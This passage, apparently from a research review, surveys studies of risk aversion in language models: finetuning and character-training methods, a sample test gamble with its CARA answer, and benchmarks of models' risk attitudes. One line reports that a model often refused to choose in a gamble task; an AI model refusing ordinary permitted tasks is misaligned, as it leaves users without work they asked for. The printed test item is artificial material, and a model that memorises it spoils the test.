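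*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) instead trains a model to improve its results on the prompts where it scores worst. The resulting model had a higher average reward on those prompts than the alternatives. This method weights outcomes by rank, so it needs no zero point and resembles rank-dependent utility more than a kinked utility function. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this method fixes the degree of risk aversion during training, and proposes a single model whose users can adjust it afterwards. Both methods concern risk in the training score, whereas Thornley and MacAskill want AI systems to be cautious about resources.

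### Teaching language models to be cautious

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether caution about small gambles carries over to enormous ones. Before training, the model Qwen3-8B chose the safe option, labelled "Cooperate", in 2% of cases with astronomical stakes. After training on low stakes, it did so in about 70% with the best methods, which used worked examples of cautious choices, and in 52% and 39% with two other methods. This is a large improvement, but failing in about three cases out of ten makes the safeguard too unreliable to depend on, and Zhang and colleagues call consistency an open problem.

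Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead wrote a description of a risk-averse character, including the CARA function, and trained four models to behave as if they were always reading it. The training used open-ended situations rather than menus of numerical gambles. On the usual menus, the character-trained models were competitive with models trained on that format. When the format changed, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models made the CARA choice in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46–57% for the other methods. On two Gemma models, the other methods did as well as character training or better.

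One of their test questions gives the model a bank balance of $70,000 and two options:

- a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000;
- an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000.

An agent with this CARA utility function chooses the second option, which is worth about $665,000 less on average, because the chance of losing $70,000 outweighs everything else.

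Some models may have learned to be cautious without learning how cautious to be. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question near the point where a CARA agent would be indifferent. All four models also came to favor immediate rewards more, which nobody had intended.

### What attitudes do models have already?

Without special training, many new models are close to risk neutral. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and measured the sure amount they considered equally good. That amount rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Their method gives 9.49 for a perfectly risk-neutral agent. Newer models more often calculated the expected value and chose accordingly. Claude Opus 5 was more risk averse, and its answers depended more on how the experimenters presented the choice.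 Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose.

This gamble contains no losses, so it cannot reveal a kink at the model's current wealth. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared choices described as gains with choices described as losses. Conversational models were sensitive to the difference, but models trained to reason step by step were not. A reference point that moves with the wording could explain the conversational models' sensitivity, but the reasoning models' results suggest that not every language model picks up this kind of loss aversion from human writing.

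Training a model not to harm people can also make it more cautious with money. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2–8% fall in its appetite for risk, and the caution carried over into its economic forecasts. Concern for others and caution about money are separate in a utility function, but training a model for one may also produce some of the other.
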